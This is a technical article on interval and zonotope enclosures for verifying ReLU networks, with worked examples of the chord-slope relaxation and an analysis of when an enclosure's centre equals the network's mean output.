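# Interval and zonotope enclosures of ReLU network outputs, and when they preserve the mean

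## How intervals and zonotopes enclose the outputs of a ReLU network

An enclosure of a neural network's outputs is a simple set, such as a box, that contains every output the network can give for a given set of inputs. Engineers compute enclosures to prove that a network behaves acceptably on all those inputs. For example, they may prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly, or that a robot's controller never commands a dangerous speed. Some researchers also read the centre of an enclosure as the network's average output. This is a separate claim from the worst-case bound, and whether it is true depends on how the enclosure passes through the network's layers.

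### The network, its inputs and the exact output set

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. An affine layer maps a vector x to Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. The ReLU then replaces each coordinate z, called a neuron's pre-activation, with max(0, z). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the one-neuron example max(0, 2x + 1), which outputs 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = -1.

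The usual input set is a box of radius ε around one input, which contains all points whose every coordinate lies within ε of the original. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) uses this box for images, where it covers every way of changing each pixel by at most ε. An enclosure is sound if it contains the network's output for every point of the box. If a sound enclosure contains no unsafe output, the network is safe on the whole box. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the network may produce an unsafe output or the enclosure may be too large.

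Computing the exact output set by trying every input is impractical. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a single image of a handwritten 8 whose 84 brightest pixels may become brighter. In 64-bit arithmetic, this allows more than 10^1154 different images.

Working from the network's formula also produces a huge number of cases, for a different reason. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a single affine map whose outputs are easy to describe. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a bound of order n^((ℓ-1)d) on the number of these affine pieces for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. With ten inputs, three layers and a hundred neurons per hidden layer, the bound is of order 10^40.

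Computing the exact output set is NP-hard, as Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, citing a 2017 proof by Katz and others. Froese and colleagues show that going through the pieces one at a time is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, provided the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds (a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles need exponential time). They also prove that approximating a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A fast enclosure must therefore be too large on some networks, and the practical question is how much too large.

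The fast methods all work layer by layer. They enclose the outputs of the first layer, use that enclosure as the input set of the second, and continue through the last layer. The final enclosure is sound if every step is sound.

### Intervals

An interval enclosure gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. For an affine layer it is easier to work with the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u - l)/2, because the layer acts on them separately:

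new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which every input's deviation pushes the neuron's value in the same direction. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes a tiny network that is convenient for trying this out. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ - x₂. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, and all biases are zero.

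Both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. After the affine layer, the pre-activations have centres 1 and 0, both with radius 1, so their bounds are [0, 2] and [-1, 1]. ReLU maps these to [0, 2] and [0, 1], and adding them gives an output range of [0, 3].

The true range is only [0, 2]. The first neuron reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, and then the second neuron outputs 0. Interval propagation cannot represent this dependence because it gives each neuron its own range and adds the two maxima as though they could occur together.

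### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are the generators, and each factor in the vector β ranges independently between -1 and 1. (Many papers call the factors noise symbols and write them as ε, but here ε is the radius of the input box.) Each point is reached from the centre by moving forwards or backwards along each generator by at most its length. A box of radius ε around x is the zonotope with centre x and generator matrix εI, where I is the identity matrix.

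The method needs three operations on these sets, and all of them are cheap.

- **Affine map.** Applying Wx + b to a zonotope gives the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG. The result is exact.
- **Interval hull.** The smallest box around a zonotope has bounds c - |G|1 and c + |G|1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Each neuron's radius is the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.
- **Minkowski sum with an interval.** Adding every point of an interval [l, u] to every point of the zonotope moves the centre by (l + u)/2 and appends one generator per coordinate, of length (u - l)/2.

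In the small network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5β₂. The affine layer turns these into pre-activations 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ and 0.5β₁ - 0.5β₂. Both contain the same two factors, so they cannot vary independently. Together they fill a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, -1). The diamond's interval hull is the box [0, 2] × [-1, 1] from the interval calculation, which has twice the area.

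The interval method is a special case of the zonotope method. A box with radii r is a zonotope whose generators are the columns of diag(r). Applying the affine map to this zonotope and taking the interval hull gives a box with radii |W|r. Interval propagation amounts to doing this at every layer, discarding the shared factors each time.

### The ReLU step

ReLU bends a zonotope at zero, and a bent zonotope is generally not a zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, handle this one neuron at a time:

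1. Compute the neuron's bounds l and u from the interval hull.
2. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly the pre-activation. Such a neuron is stable and costs nothing.
3. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Replace ReLU by a straight line of slope λ. The usual choice is the chord slope λ* = u/(u - l), the slope of the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph on [l, u].
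4. Bound the error, meaning the difference between max(0, x) and λx over the whole of [l, u]. The difference is made of straight pieces, so its extremes can only lie at l, 0 or u.
5. Multiply the neuron's centre and its row of G by λ, then add the interval of errors as a Minkowski sum.

At the chord slope, the error is 0 at x = 0 and -ul/(u - l) at both ends. The interval of errors therefore has its midpoint at h = -ul/(2(u - l)), and its half-height is also h. The neuron's new value is

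y = λ*x + h + hβ_new

with a fresh factor β_new between -1 and 1. The term hβ_new lets y lie anywhere in a sloping band that contains the ReLU graph. Singh and colleagues proved that, among zonotope approximations that alter only this one neuron, the chord slope gives the band with the smallest area.

For a neuron with bounds [-1, 1], the chord slope is 0.5 and h is 0.25, so y = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25β_new. The band runs from 0.5x up to 0.5x + 0.5. ReLU touches the top edge at x = -1 and x = 1 and the bottom edge at x = 0.

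The midpoint h must be added to the centre only once. The Minkowski sum already adds it, but Koller and colleagues' algorithm listing also adds it one line earlier. Following the listing literally would lift the band in the example to between 0.5x + 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.75, which is unsound because it excludes ReLU's value at zero. Wendl and colleagues state the step without the extra term.

### What the shared factors buy, and what they cost

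Back in the small network, the first neuron is stable and passes unchanged. The second has bounds [-1, 1], so its output becomes 0.25 + 0.25β₁ - 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃. Adding the two gives

1.25 + 0.75β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃

with range [0, 2.5]. The improvement over intervals comes from β₂, which enters the first neuron with coefficient 0.5 and the second with -0.25. Half of its effect cancels. Intervals would have added the two absolute values.

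Athavale and colleagues work the same example but use 0.5 + 0.5β₃ as the new term, where the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25β₃. Their enclosure is sound, but the band is twice as tall as necessary, which eliminates the whole gain.

| Output of the small network | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Zonotope, chord slope | [0, 2.5] | 1.25 |
| Zonotope with the taller band of Athavale and colleagues | [0, 3] | 1.5 |
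| Intervals | [0, 3] | 1.5 |

For a single neuron, though, a zonotope can be looser than an interval. The neuron 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25β_new has an interval hull of [-0.5, 1], which includes negative values that no ReLU outputs, while the interval method gives the exact range, [0, 1]. The zonotope's benefit appears only when a later layer combines neurons that share factors.

Each unstable neuron adds a generator to the zonotope, and later layers must propagate it. Koller and colleagues bound the number of generators by the number of inputs plus the number of neurons in all layers. With q generators, a pass through the network takes about q times as long as evaluating it at a single point, whereas an interval pass takes only a few times as long as one evaluation.

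A larger input box makes more neurons unstable, which also slows the method. Singh and colleagues saw this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 34,688 hidden units, trained for robustness. At a radius of 0.1, their verifier proved 97% of the properties they tested, in 5 seconds on average. At 0.3, it proved 37% and took 17 seconds. Part of that drop may be because the network violates more of the properties at the larger radius, since a proof can fail either because the network has a bad output or because the enclosure is too loose.

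### Origins and present use

Zonotopes were used in control theory and in the analysis of rounding errors in programs before Gehr and colleagues applied them to neural networks in 2018 with an analyser called AI2. AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a framework from program analysis for running a program on simple sets instead of single values. It handles each ReLU by splitting the inputs into non-negative and negative cases, then joins the two resulting zonotopes into one.

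Singh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AI2, considered that join slow and imprecise. Later the same year they introduced DeepZ, which replaced the join with the closed formula above. On a network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was clearly faster and more precise than AI2. It also scaled to 88,500 hidden units, where a proof took 133 seconds on average. DeepZ rounds its coefficients outwards, so the guarantee holds under floating-point arithmetic.

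The formula has hardly changed since. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use it with the same slope and fresh factor, and call it standard. They study the error from storing a network's weights at low precision. Plain zonotopes bounded that error nearly 300 times faster on average than the symbolic method used for comparison. They also tried constrained zonotopes, which add the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unstable neuron. These conditions remove the impossible negative outputs, but computing the bounds then requires linear programming.

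*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies the step to robot policies driven by camera images, with one new generator for each coordinate whose range crosses zero. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend the chord-slope construction to tanh, a smooth activation function, to steer a simulated drone with a hanging load through a gate. The drone got through in all five attempts when they checked the whole set of possible states, but in only one of five when they checked just the estimated state. Five attempts are few, but the comparison shows why relying on the estimated state alone can mislead.

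### Range and average

Everything so far concerns the range of an enclosure, that is, whether it contains all outputs and how much wider it is than necessary. Wendl and colleagues also explicitly consider its average. They place a uniform distribution on the factors, conclude that the expected value of a zonotope is its centre, and use this interpretation in training.

This is correct for the zonotope itself, and it holds under weaker assumptions than they make. The expected value of c + Gβ is c + G·E[β], which equals c whenever every factor has mean zero, even if the factors are not uniform or independent.

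The network's true mean is a different quantity, the average of its actual outputs when the inputs follow some distribution. The inputs then determine the new factors. For the neuron with bounds [-1, 1], the actual output is max(0, x), and the formula gives that value only when β_new = 2|x| - 1. This factor is -1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = ±1, so its mean depends on how x is distributed. The mean is zero if the pre-activation x is uniformly distributed over [-1, 1], but the enclosure is constructed without assuming a uniform distribution.

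If the pre-activation is -1 or 1 with equal probability, the neuron's mean output is 0.5. If it is instead 0 with probability 0.9 and -1 or 1 with probability 0.05 each, the mean output is 0.05. The bounds are the same in both cases, so both have the same sound enclosure, with centre 0.25. The centre bias, meaning the centre minus the true mean, is -0.25 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

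## One ReLU with a uniformly distributed input

The two biased examples above used the same enclosure and differed only in the distribution of the pre-activation. Wendl and colleagues proved that when the pre-activation is uniform on [l, u], the centre of the enclosure equals the mean of the ReLU output for any l and u.

### The proposition and its three cases

In the version that Wendl and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, the result is Proposition 5. They treat an affine map and a ReLU as two separate layers and write L_k for the k-th layer. Suppose that a zonotope with interval hull [l, u] enters layer k, and that the enclosure step turns it into a new zonotope. Then

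centre of the new zonotope = mean of L_k(x), for x uniform on [l, u].

In a layer with many neurons, [l, u] is a box and x is uniform on it. The proposition also requires the enclosure step to have the smallest possible approximation errors, which for an unstable neuron means using the chord slope.

The interval hull of a zonotope is symmetric about the zonotope's centre c, so a uniform x on the hull has mean c. An affine layer maps x to Wx + b, which has mean Wc + b, the centre of the new zonotope. The same is true for any distribution of x with mean c.

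**Stable neurons.** If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves every value in [l, u] unchanged, so the centre and the mean both stay at (l + u)/2. If u ≤ 0, both are 0.

**Unstable neurons.** A uniform x on [l, u] is positive with probability u/(u - l), and its average when positive is u/2. When x is negative, ReLU outputs 0. The mean output is therefore

u/(u - l) × u/2 = u²/(2(u - l)).

The enclosure step multiplies the old centre by the chord slope and adds h, which gives

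λ*(l + u)/2 + h = u(l + u)/(2(u - l)) - ul/(2(u - l)) = u²/(2(u - l)).

The two values are the same, so the centre bias is zero.

For example, if x is uniform on [-1, 1], the pre-activation of Albarghouthi's neuron max(0, 2x + 1) is uniform on [-1, 3], so λ* = 0.75 and h = 0.375. The neuron's mean output is 9/8 = 1.125. The pre-activation has centre 1, so the zonotope's centre is 0.75 × 1 + 0.375 = 1.125, which equals the mean output. The full zonotope is 1.125 + 1.5β₁ + 0.375β₂, where β₁ is x and β₂ is the new factor.

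| Enclosure of max(0, 2x + 1) | Range | Centre | Centre bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [0, 3] | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Zonotope, chord slope | [-0.75, 3] | 1.125 | 0 |

In this example, the zonotope is centred on the mean output but is a quarter wider than necessary. The interval matches the output range exactly, but its midpoint is too high by h. This bias equals h in general, since the interval's midpoint is u/2, which exceeds the mean output under a uniform input by -ul/(2(u - l)).

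### Why the errors cancel

The match has a simple geometric explanation. The error is ReLU(x) minus the line λ*x + h, which runs along the middle of the band. The error falls linearly from h at x = l to -h at x = 0, then rises linearly to h at x = u. Because x is uniformly distributed, the error averages to zero on each of these two segments, and so over the whole interval.

In the example, the error is 0.375 at -1, -0.375 at 0 and 0.375 at 3. It averages to zero on each side of 0, so it doesn't matter that the positive side is three times as long as the negative side. The mean of ReLU therefore equals the mean of the line, which is the line's value at the midpoint of [l, u]. This value is the zonotope's centre.

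A uniform input is sufficient for an unbiased centre but not necessary. The argument relies only on the input's mean being the midpoint of [l, u] and the error averaging to zero, and some other distributions also have both properties. If the pre-activation in the example is -0.5 with probability 0.25 and 1.5 with probability 0.75, its mean is still 1. The line crosses the ReLU graph at exactly those two points, so the error is zero at both and the mean output is still 1.125.

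### The same line has the smallest maximum error

The error reaches the same size, h, at three points, with alternating signs, so no line approximates ReLU on [l, u] with a smaller maximum error than λ*x + h.

To see why, suppose another line stayed closer than h to ReLU everywhere. At l, ReLU is h above the line λ*x + h, so the other line would have to be above λ*x + h there. Similarly, it would have to be below λ*x + h at 0 and above it at u. But the difference between two straight lines is linear and can change sign only once, so no such line exists.

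Pafnuty Chebyshev proved the general result in 1854, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev theorem*. A polynomial of degree n is the best uniform approximation to a continuous function exactly when the error reaches its maximum size, with alternating signs, at n + 2 points. A sloping line has degree 1, so its error must do this at three points. Mayans (2006), in *The Chebyshev Equioscillation Theorem*, adds that the best approximation is unique.

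Singh and colleagues had found the same enclosure by minimising the band's area, without considering averages. The two criteria agree because the band always has width u - l, so minimising its area also minimises its height. At the chord slope the area is 2h(u - l) = -ul, which is 3 in the example.

But equal errors of alternating sign at three points do not guarantee that the mean is preserved. Mayans approximates x² on [-1, 1] by the constant 1/2. The errors at -1, 0 and 1 are 1/2, -1/2 and 1/2, so no other line has a smaller maximum error. The mean of x² for a uniform x is 1/3, so a centre of 1/2 is too high by 1/6. The error is curved and is negative on about 71% of the interval. The ReLU error averages to zero because it is linear between the three points.

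Smooth activation functions have the same problem as x². In an earlier version of their paper, Wendl and colleagues stated the equality for any neural network, although their proof covered only affine and ReLU layers. The 2026 version restricts it to ReLU networks, and the restriction is necessary. For example, enclosing tanh on [0, 2] with the chord slope, as Koller and colleagues do, gives a centre of about 0.62, but the mean of tanh for a uniform input is about 0.66. The controllers in the reinforcement learning experiments have ReLU hidden layers but end in a tanh that keeps each command within its limits, and the proposition does not cover that tanh.

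### The original proof

Wendl and colleagues derive the slope instead of assuming it. They replace ReLU on [l, u] with a general line mx + t and choose first t, then m.

1. **Choose the offset t.** They require the line's value at the midpoint, m(l + u)/2 + t, to equal the mean output. To find that mean, they work out the distribution of the output. A share -l/(u - l) of the inputs is negative and produces a spike at 0, and the rest have density 1/(u - l) between 0 and u. The mean is again u²/(2(u - l)), so t = ½(u²/(u - l) - m(l + u)).
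2. **Choose the slope m.** They look for the slope that makes the largest error as small as possible. As before, only the points l, 0 and u matter, which leaves three errors to compare: |ml + t| at l, |t| at 0 and |mu + t - u| at u.

With t chosen in this way, each error is the absolute value of a linear function of m. If one error is larger than the other two, a small change in m reduces it, so the best slope must be one at which two errors are equal. Equating the errors at l and 0 gives m = 0 or m = λ*. For l and u, the only solution is λ*. For 0 and u, the solutions are 1 and λ*. (An intermediate line of the last calculation contains +u where it should have -u, but the solutions are correct.)

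The proof ends by observing that λ* solves all three equations. This does not quite show that it beats slopes 0 and 1, which are also candidates. Comparing them directly completes the argument. For bounds [-1, 3], the errors are:

| Slope m | Offset t | Error at -1 | Error at 0 | Error at 3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 0.75 (chord) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
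| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

For general bounds, the largest error is at least u/2 at slope 0 and at least -l/2 at slope 1. Both are greater than h, so the largest error is always smaller at the chord slope.

This approach explains where the slope comes from, but it imposes the condition on the mean, which the enclosure step never uses. A verifier instead centres the band halfway between the largest and smallest errors. Koller and colleagues point out that the line's initial offset does not affect the enclosure. At the chord slope, the halfway point and the offset required by the mean are both h. At any other slope they differ, and the computed centre is too high.

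The shorter proof avoids this difficulty by starting from the enclosure that verifiers compute. Its alternating-error argument also shows that the chord-slope line has a smaller error than every other line. This result is stronger than that of Wendl and colleagues, who compare only lines that satisfy the condition on the mean.

### From one layer to a whole network

The proposition uses a uniform x in place of the values that actually enter the layer. This substitution is accurate for a network with a single input, uniform on an interval, and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each pre-activation has the form wx + b, so it is uniform on its own interval, and each neuron's centre is its true mean. The output layer is affine, so it preserves means even when the neurons depend on one another. The centre of the final enclosure is therefore the exact mean of the network's output, for any number of hidden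 neurons.

With several inputs, a pre-activation is usually a weighted sum of uniform variables, which is not uniform. Even with a single input, a second ReLU can cause a bias. Suppose we apply ReLU twice in the example. The second ReLU doesn't change the real outputs, which are already non-negative, so their mean stays at 1.125. But the enclosure that enters the second ReLU has the range [-0.75, 3], so the method treats the neuron as unstable and moves the centre to 9/7.5 = 1.2, the mean of ReLU for a uniform input on that range. The final centre is therefore 0.075 too high, even though the proposition is true at both steps.

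The cause is a difference in shape. The first ReLU's real output is exactly 0 a quarter of the time and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 3. The zonotope with uniform factors has a density that is flat from 0 to 2.25 and slopes down to zero at -0.75 and 3. It places an eighth of its probability on negative values, which the neuron never outputs. Its range is wider than that of the real output, but its standard deviation is smaller, at about 0.89 compared with 0.99. The two distributions have the same mean, but the next ReLU's mean output depends on the whole distribution.

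### A comparison with sampled outputs

Wendl and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a figure for one ReLU network. They draw inputs uniformly from the perturbation set, run them through the network and plot the resulting density for the first neuron of each layer. They also plot the density of the zonotope with uniform factors, the interval before each activation and the transformed interval after it. After a ReLU, the mean of the transformed interval equals the zonotope's centre, as the proposition requires. This value differs from the mean of the sampled outputs by what they call "only small deviations". They describe the method as a "single-layer variational approximation", meaning that it replaces the true distribution at each layer with the simpler distribution of a zonotope.

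The proof already implies that the interval's mean matches the zonotope's centre, so the plots add no evidence for this. The deviation from the sampled mean does need an experiment, but the evidence is limited to one network and one neuron per layer, chosen by its position in the layer. If that neuron is stable, its ReLU adds no bias of its own, and the plot gives little information about the unstable neurons in the same layer.

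Small deviations can also add up. If the centres of a hundred neurons are each 0.01 too high, and the next layer adds them with weights of 1, the sum is too high by 1. If half the weights are -1, the deviations cancel. Testing one neuron per layer cannot distinguish these cases. A better test would measure the deviation at every output, as a fraction of the enclosure's width, for many inputs and several networks.

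## The same ReLU with other slopes

A line of any slope, not just the chord's, gives a sound enclosure if the band around it is tall enough to contain the ReLU graph. Some verifiers tune the slopes to suit a whole network. The slope affects both the size of the enclosure and the position of its centre. Here the pre-activation x is still uniform on [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and the slope λ varies from 0 to 1.

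### The tightest band at each slope

The error of the line λx is max(0, x) - λx. As before, only its values at three points matter:

- at x = l, the error is -λl
- at x = 0, it is 0
- at x = u, it is (1 - λ)u

None of these is negative when λ lies between 0 and 1. The error therefore ranges from 0 to the larger of the two end values, and the error half-height is

H = ½ max(-λl, (1 - λ)u).

The tightest band lies between λx and λx + 2H. Its bottom edge passes through the corner of the ReLU graph at every slope. The top edge touches the graph at its right end, (u, u), when λ is less than the chord slope, and at its left end, (l, 0), when λ is greater. When λ equals the chord slope, the top edge touches both ends, and H equals h.

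Singh and colleagues use bands steeper than the chord, up to slope 1, and keep them sound by passing the top edge through (l, 0). Albarghouthi stops at the chord slope and warns that a steeper band would no longer cover the graph, which is true only if the top edge still passes through (u, u). At slope 1, for example, that top edge would coincide with the bottom edge, y = x, and the band would miss ReLU's output for every negative x.

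In the plane of inputs and outputs, the band is a parallelogram with vertical sides. Its width is u - l and its height is 2H, so its area is 2H(u - l). The area shrinks as λ rises to the chord slope and grows beyond it.

### Where the centre goes

The centre of the enclosure is the height of the band's middle line at the midpoint of [l, u], which is λ(l + u)/2 + H. Substituting H gives

centre = (u + λl)/2 for λ ≤ λ*

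centre = λu/2 for λ ≥ λ*

The true mean is u²/(2(u - l)), or λ*u/2. Subtracting it from the centre gives

centre bias = |l|(λ* - λ)/2 for λ ≤ λ*

centre bias = u(λ - λ*)/2 for λ ≥ λ*

The bias is never negative, and it vanishes only at the chord slope. At slopes 0 and 1 it equals h.

For the neuron max(0, 2x + 1) from the previous section, the pre-activation is uniform on [-1, 3] and the mean output is 1.125. Four slopes give these enclosures:

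| Slope λ | Centre | Centre bias | H | Area | Interval hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 12 | [0, 3] |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 6 | [-0.5, 3] |
| 0.75 (chord) | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 3 | [-0.75, 3] |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 4 | [-1, 4] |

The centre is too high at the other slopes because the band's middle line lies above the average error. To the left of zero, the error falls in a straight line from -λl to 0, so its average there is -λl/2. To the right, its average is (1 - λ)u/2. The overall average lies between these two averages, while the middle line is at H, the larger of them. The overall average equals H only when -λl = (1 - λ)u, which happens at the chord slope.

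A wrong slope affects the size of the band and the position of the centre differently. In the example, a slope that is 0.1 too low raises H by 0.15 and the bias by only 0.05, while a slope that is 0.1 too high raises H by 0.05 and the bias by 0.15. When u is larger than |l|, as here, a slope that is slightly too steep widens the band only a little but noticeably shifts the centre. When |l| is larger, a slope that is slightly too shallow does the same.

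Slopes outside the range from 0 to 1 have no advantage for this neuron. The band gets taller as the slope moves further outside that range, while the centre stays at u/2 and the bias at h.

### The interval enclosure as slope 0

Slope 0 multiplies the neuron's row of G by zero, which removes the old factors. The neuron's new value is u/2 + (u/2)β_new, which ranges over [0, u]. The interval enclosure is therefore the zonotope enclosure with slope 0.

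In the table, the enclosure with slope 0 has the largest area but the narrowest hull. Its hull is always the narrowest, because an enclosure with slope λ has hull [λl, u] up to the chord slope and [λl, λ(u - l)] beyond it, and both intervals widen as λ grows. Its area is the largest only if u is greater than |l|. The area is u(u - l) at slope 0 and |l|(u - l) at slope 1, so for a neuron with bounds [-3, 1], the band at slope 1 has three times the area of the band at slope 0.

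Albarghouthi calls the interval's box and the chord-slope parallelogram "incomparable", since the parallelogram has the smaller area but includes negative outputs. Bands with any two different slopes are also incomparable, in that neither contains the other. Their bottom edges cross at zero, so the steeper band reaches lower on the left and the shallower band reaches lower on the right.

Every band contains the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU graph. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses this triangle to connect DeepZ with a linear-programming method by Kolter and Wong. Replacing the triangle's two lower edges with a single line parallel to the top edge gives the chord-slope band, and with that line the linear-programming method gives the same enclosure as DeepZ. The triangle has half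 the area of the chord-slope band, but no zonotope can equal the triangle, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

The best slope depends on what later layers do with the neuron. Three cases show this:

- **The neuron is the network's output.** Only the hull matters, so slope 0 is best and gives the exact range.
- **A later layer adds another neuron that shares its factors.** In the small two-input network from the first section, the unstable neuron has bounds [-1, 1]. The output range is [0, 3 - λ] up to the chord slope of 0.5 and [0, 2 + λ] beyond it. The chord slope is best, with [0, 2.5].
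- **A later layer subtracts the pre-activation.** The result is max(0, x) - x, which equals max(0, -x). For x in [-1, 3] its true range is [0, 1]. Slope 1 gives exactly this range because x cancels, whereas the chord slope gives [-0.75, 1] and slope 0 gives [-3, 4].

The last case also explains why slopes 0 and 1 have the same bias. ReLU(x) = x + max(0, -x). The enclosure at slope 1 keeps x exactly and puts an interval around max(0, -x). The midpoint of that interval is too high by h, the same error as for the original neuron at slope 0.

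Software can also keep a zonotope and a separate interval for the same quantity. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* shows this in INTLAB, a toolbox for guaranteed computation. Affine arithmetic represents each quantity by a centre and shared factors, as a zonotope does. When INTLAB squares a number in [1, 3], the affine form alone gives the range [-1, 9], but interval arithmetic gives [1, 9]. INTLAB stores the intersection of the two ranges alongside the affine form. The intersection excludes zero, so INTLAB can safely take the reciprocal.

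A stored range can also prevent centre bias. In the previous section, applying ReLU twice to the example neuron moved the centre from 1.125 to 1.2, because the zonotope's hull, [-0.75, 3], made the second ReLU look unstable. If the program also stores the interval [0, 3], it treats the second ReLU as stable and leaves the zonotope unchanged, so the centre stays at the true mean. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* similarly improves the DeepZ step for neurons that have separate box bounds.

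### Why the offset cannot remove the bias

In the original proof, Wendl and colleagues find a mean-preserving offset for every slope, but the enclosure is biased at every slope except the chord slope. Their condition applies to the line before the verifier adds the error interval, and Koller and colleagues noted that this interval cancels any choice of offset.

At slope 1 in the example, the mean-preserving line is x + 0.125, which equals 1.125 at the midpoint, x = 1. Its errors range from -0.125 to 0.875, with midpoint 0.375, so adding the error interval moves the centre to 1.5. If we start from the line x instead, the value at the midpoint is 1 and the errors range from 0 to 1, with midpoint 0.5, so the centre is again 1.5.

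This happens at any slope. Raising the line by t lowers every error by t, so the Minkowski sum undoes the change. The middle line of the tightest band always has offset H, but preserving the mean requires an offset of H minus the centre bias.

An enclosure can keep the mean-preserving offset by using a wider band than the tightest one. The band extends equally far above and below the line, and its half-height is the line's largest error, H plus the centre bias. This enclosure is sound and its centre is unbiased, but its bottom edge is lower than necessary by twice the bias. At slope 1 in the example, the half-height rises from 0.5 to 0.875 and the area from 4 to 7.

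Wendl and colleagues choose the slope that minimises this taller half-height. Both of its parts, H and the bias, are smallest at the chord slope, so minimising H alone gives the same slope.

Fitting the line by regression has the same problem. Koller and colleagues note that earlier set-based methods used polynomial regression to approximate activation functions. A least-squares line always passes through the mean of the data. For points spread evenly over [-1, 3], it has a slope of about 0.84 and equals the mean output, 1.125, at the midpoint. Adding the error interval raises the centre to about 1.27, so a good fit on average does not guarantee an unbiased enclosure.

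### Which slope minimises which error

We can choose the slope to minimise the maximum error, the area of the band, the width of the hull or the centre bias. For a single ReLU with a uniform input, the chord slope minimises all of these except the width of the hull, which is smallest at slope 0.

Minimising the maximum error leads to the same choice as minimising the area for other functions too, as Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (2003). Minimising the centre bias can lead to a different choice, as it did for x² and tanh in the previous section. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, minimises the area for convex functions in general. It finds the point where the function is lowest relative to a line of the chosen slope. For ReLU this point is 0, and for the exponential function with slope μ it is ln μ.

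Affine arithmetic has long offered a choice between the Chebyshev approximation, which has a small error, and the minimum-range approximation, which has a narrow hull and preserves signs (lecture slides from IMPA, a mathematics institute in Brazil). For ReLU, minimum range means slope 0, so the approximation loses all connection with the input. For smooth increasing functions, it can keep some of that connection. Singh and colleagues use a minimum-range rule for the sigmoid and tanh functions, in which the hull must match the function's true range and the slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends. For an unstable ReLU, the end slopes are 0 and 1, so the same rule would give the interval enclosure. Koller and colleagues use the chord slope for sigmoid and tanh as well, and prove that the area is never larger than under Singh and colleagues' rule.

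A smaller area in one step does not guarantee a narrower final range. INTLAB's demonstration evaluates sin(x - x²) for x between 0.5 and 0.6. The minimum-range mode gives [0.2377, 0.2475], while the Chebyshev mode gives [0.2377, 0.2499], which is about a quarter wider.

For ReLU, a zonotope cannot have both the narrowest sound hull and an unbiased centre. Its hull is symmetric about its centre and must include the largest output, u, to be sound. If the centre is the true mean, the hull must therefore extend as far below the mean as u is above it. In the example, u = 3 is 1.875 above the mean of 1.125, so the hull must extend down to -0.75, although ReLU outputs are never negative. The chord-slope enclosure extends exactly that far, so no sound zonotope centred on the mean has a narrower hull. Between slope 0 and the chord slope, the top of the hull stays at u, and reducing the bias by any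 amount widens the hull by twice that amount.

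## A ReLU fed by many inputs

A neuron in the first layer of a real network usually adds up many weighted inputs. Its pre-activation is then not uniform even when every input is, and the centre of its enclosure need not equal its mean output. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ of the two-input network from the first section are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the second neuron's pre-activation, x₁ - x₂, is near 0 more often than near -1 or 1. The neuron's mean output is 1/6, but its enclosure has centre 1/4. The other neuron is stable and has mean 1, so the network's mean output is about 1.17, while the zonotope's centre is 1.25.

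### How a sum concentrates

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron has the form

x = c + a₁U₁ + … + a_dU_d

where the U's are independent and uniform on [-1, 1], and each coefficient is the neuron's weight for that input times the input's radius. The hull has radius r = |a₁| + … + |a_d| and bounds l = c - r and u = c + r. At the chord slope, the centre of the enclosure is

u²/(2(u - l)) = (c + r)²/(4r).

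This depends only on c and r, so it is the same whether the radius comes from one input or from a thousand.

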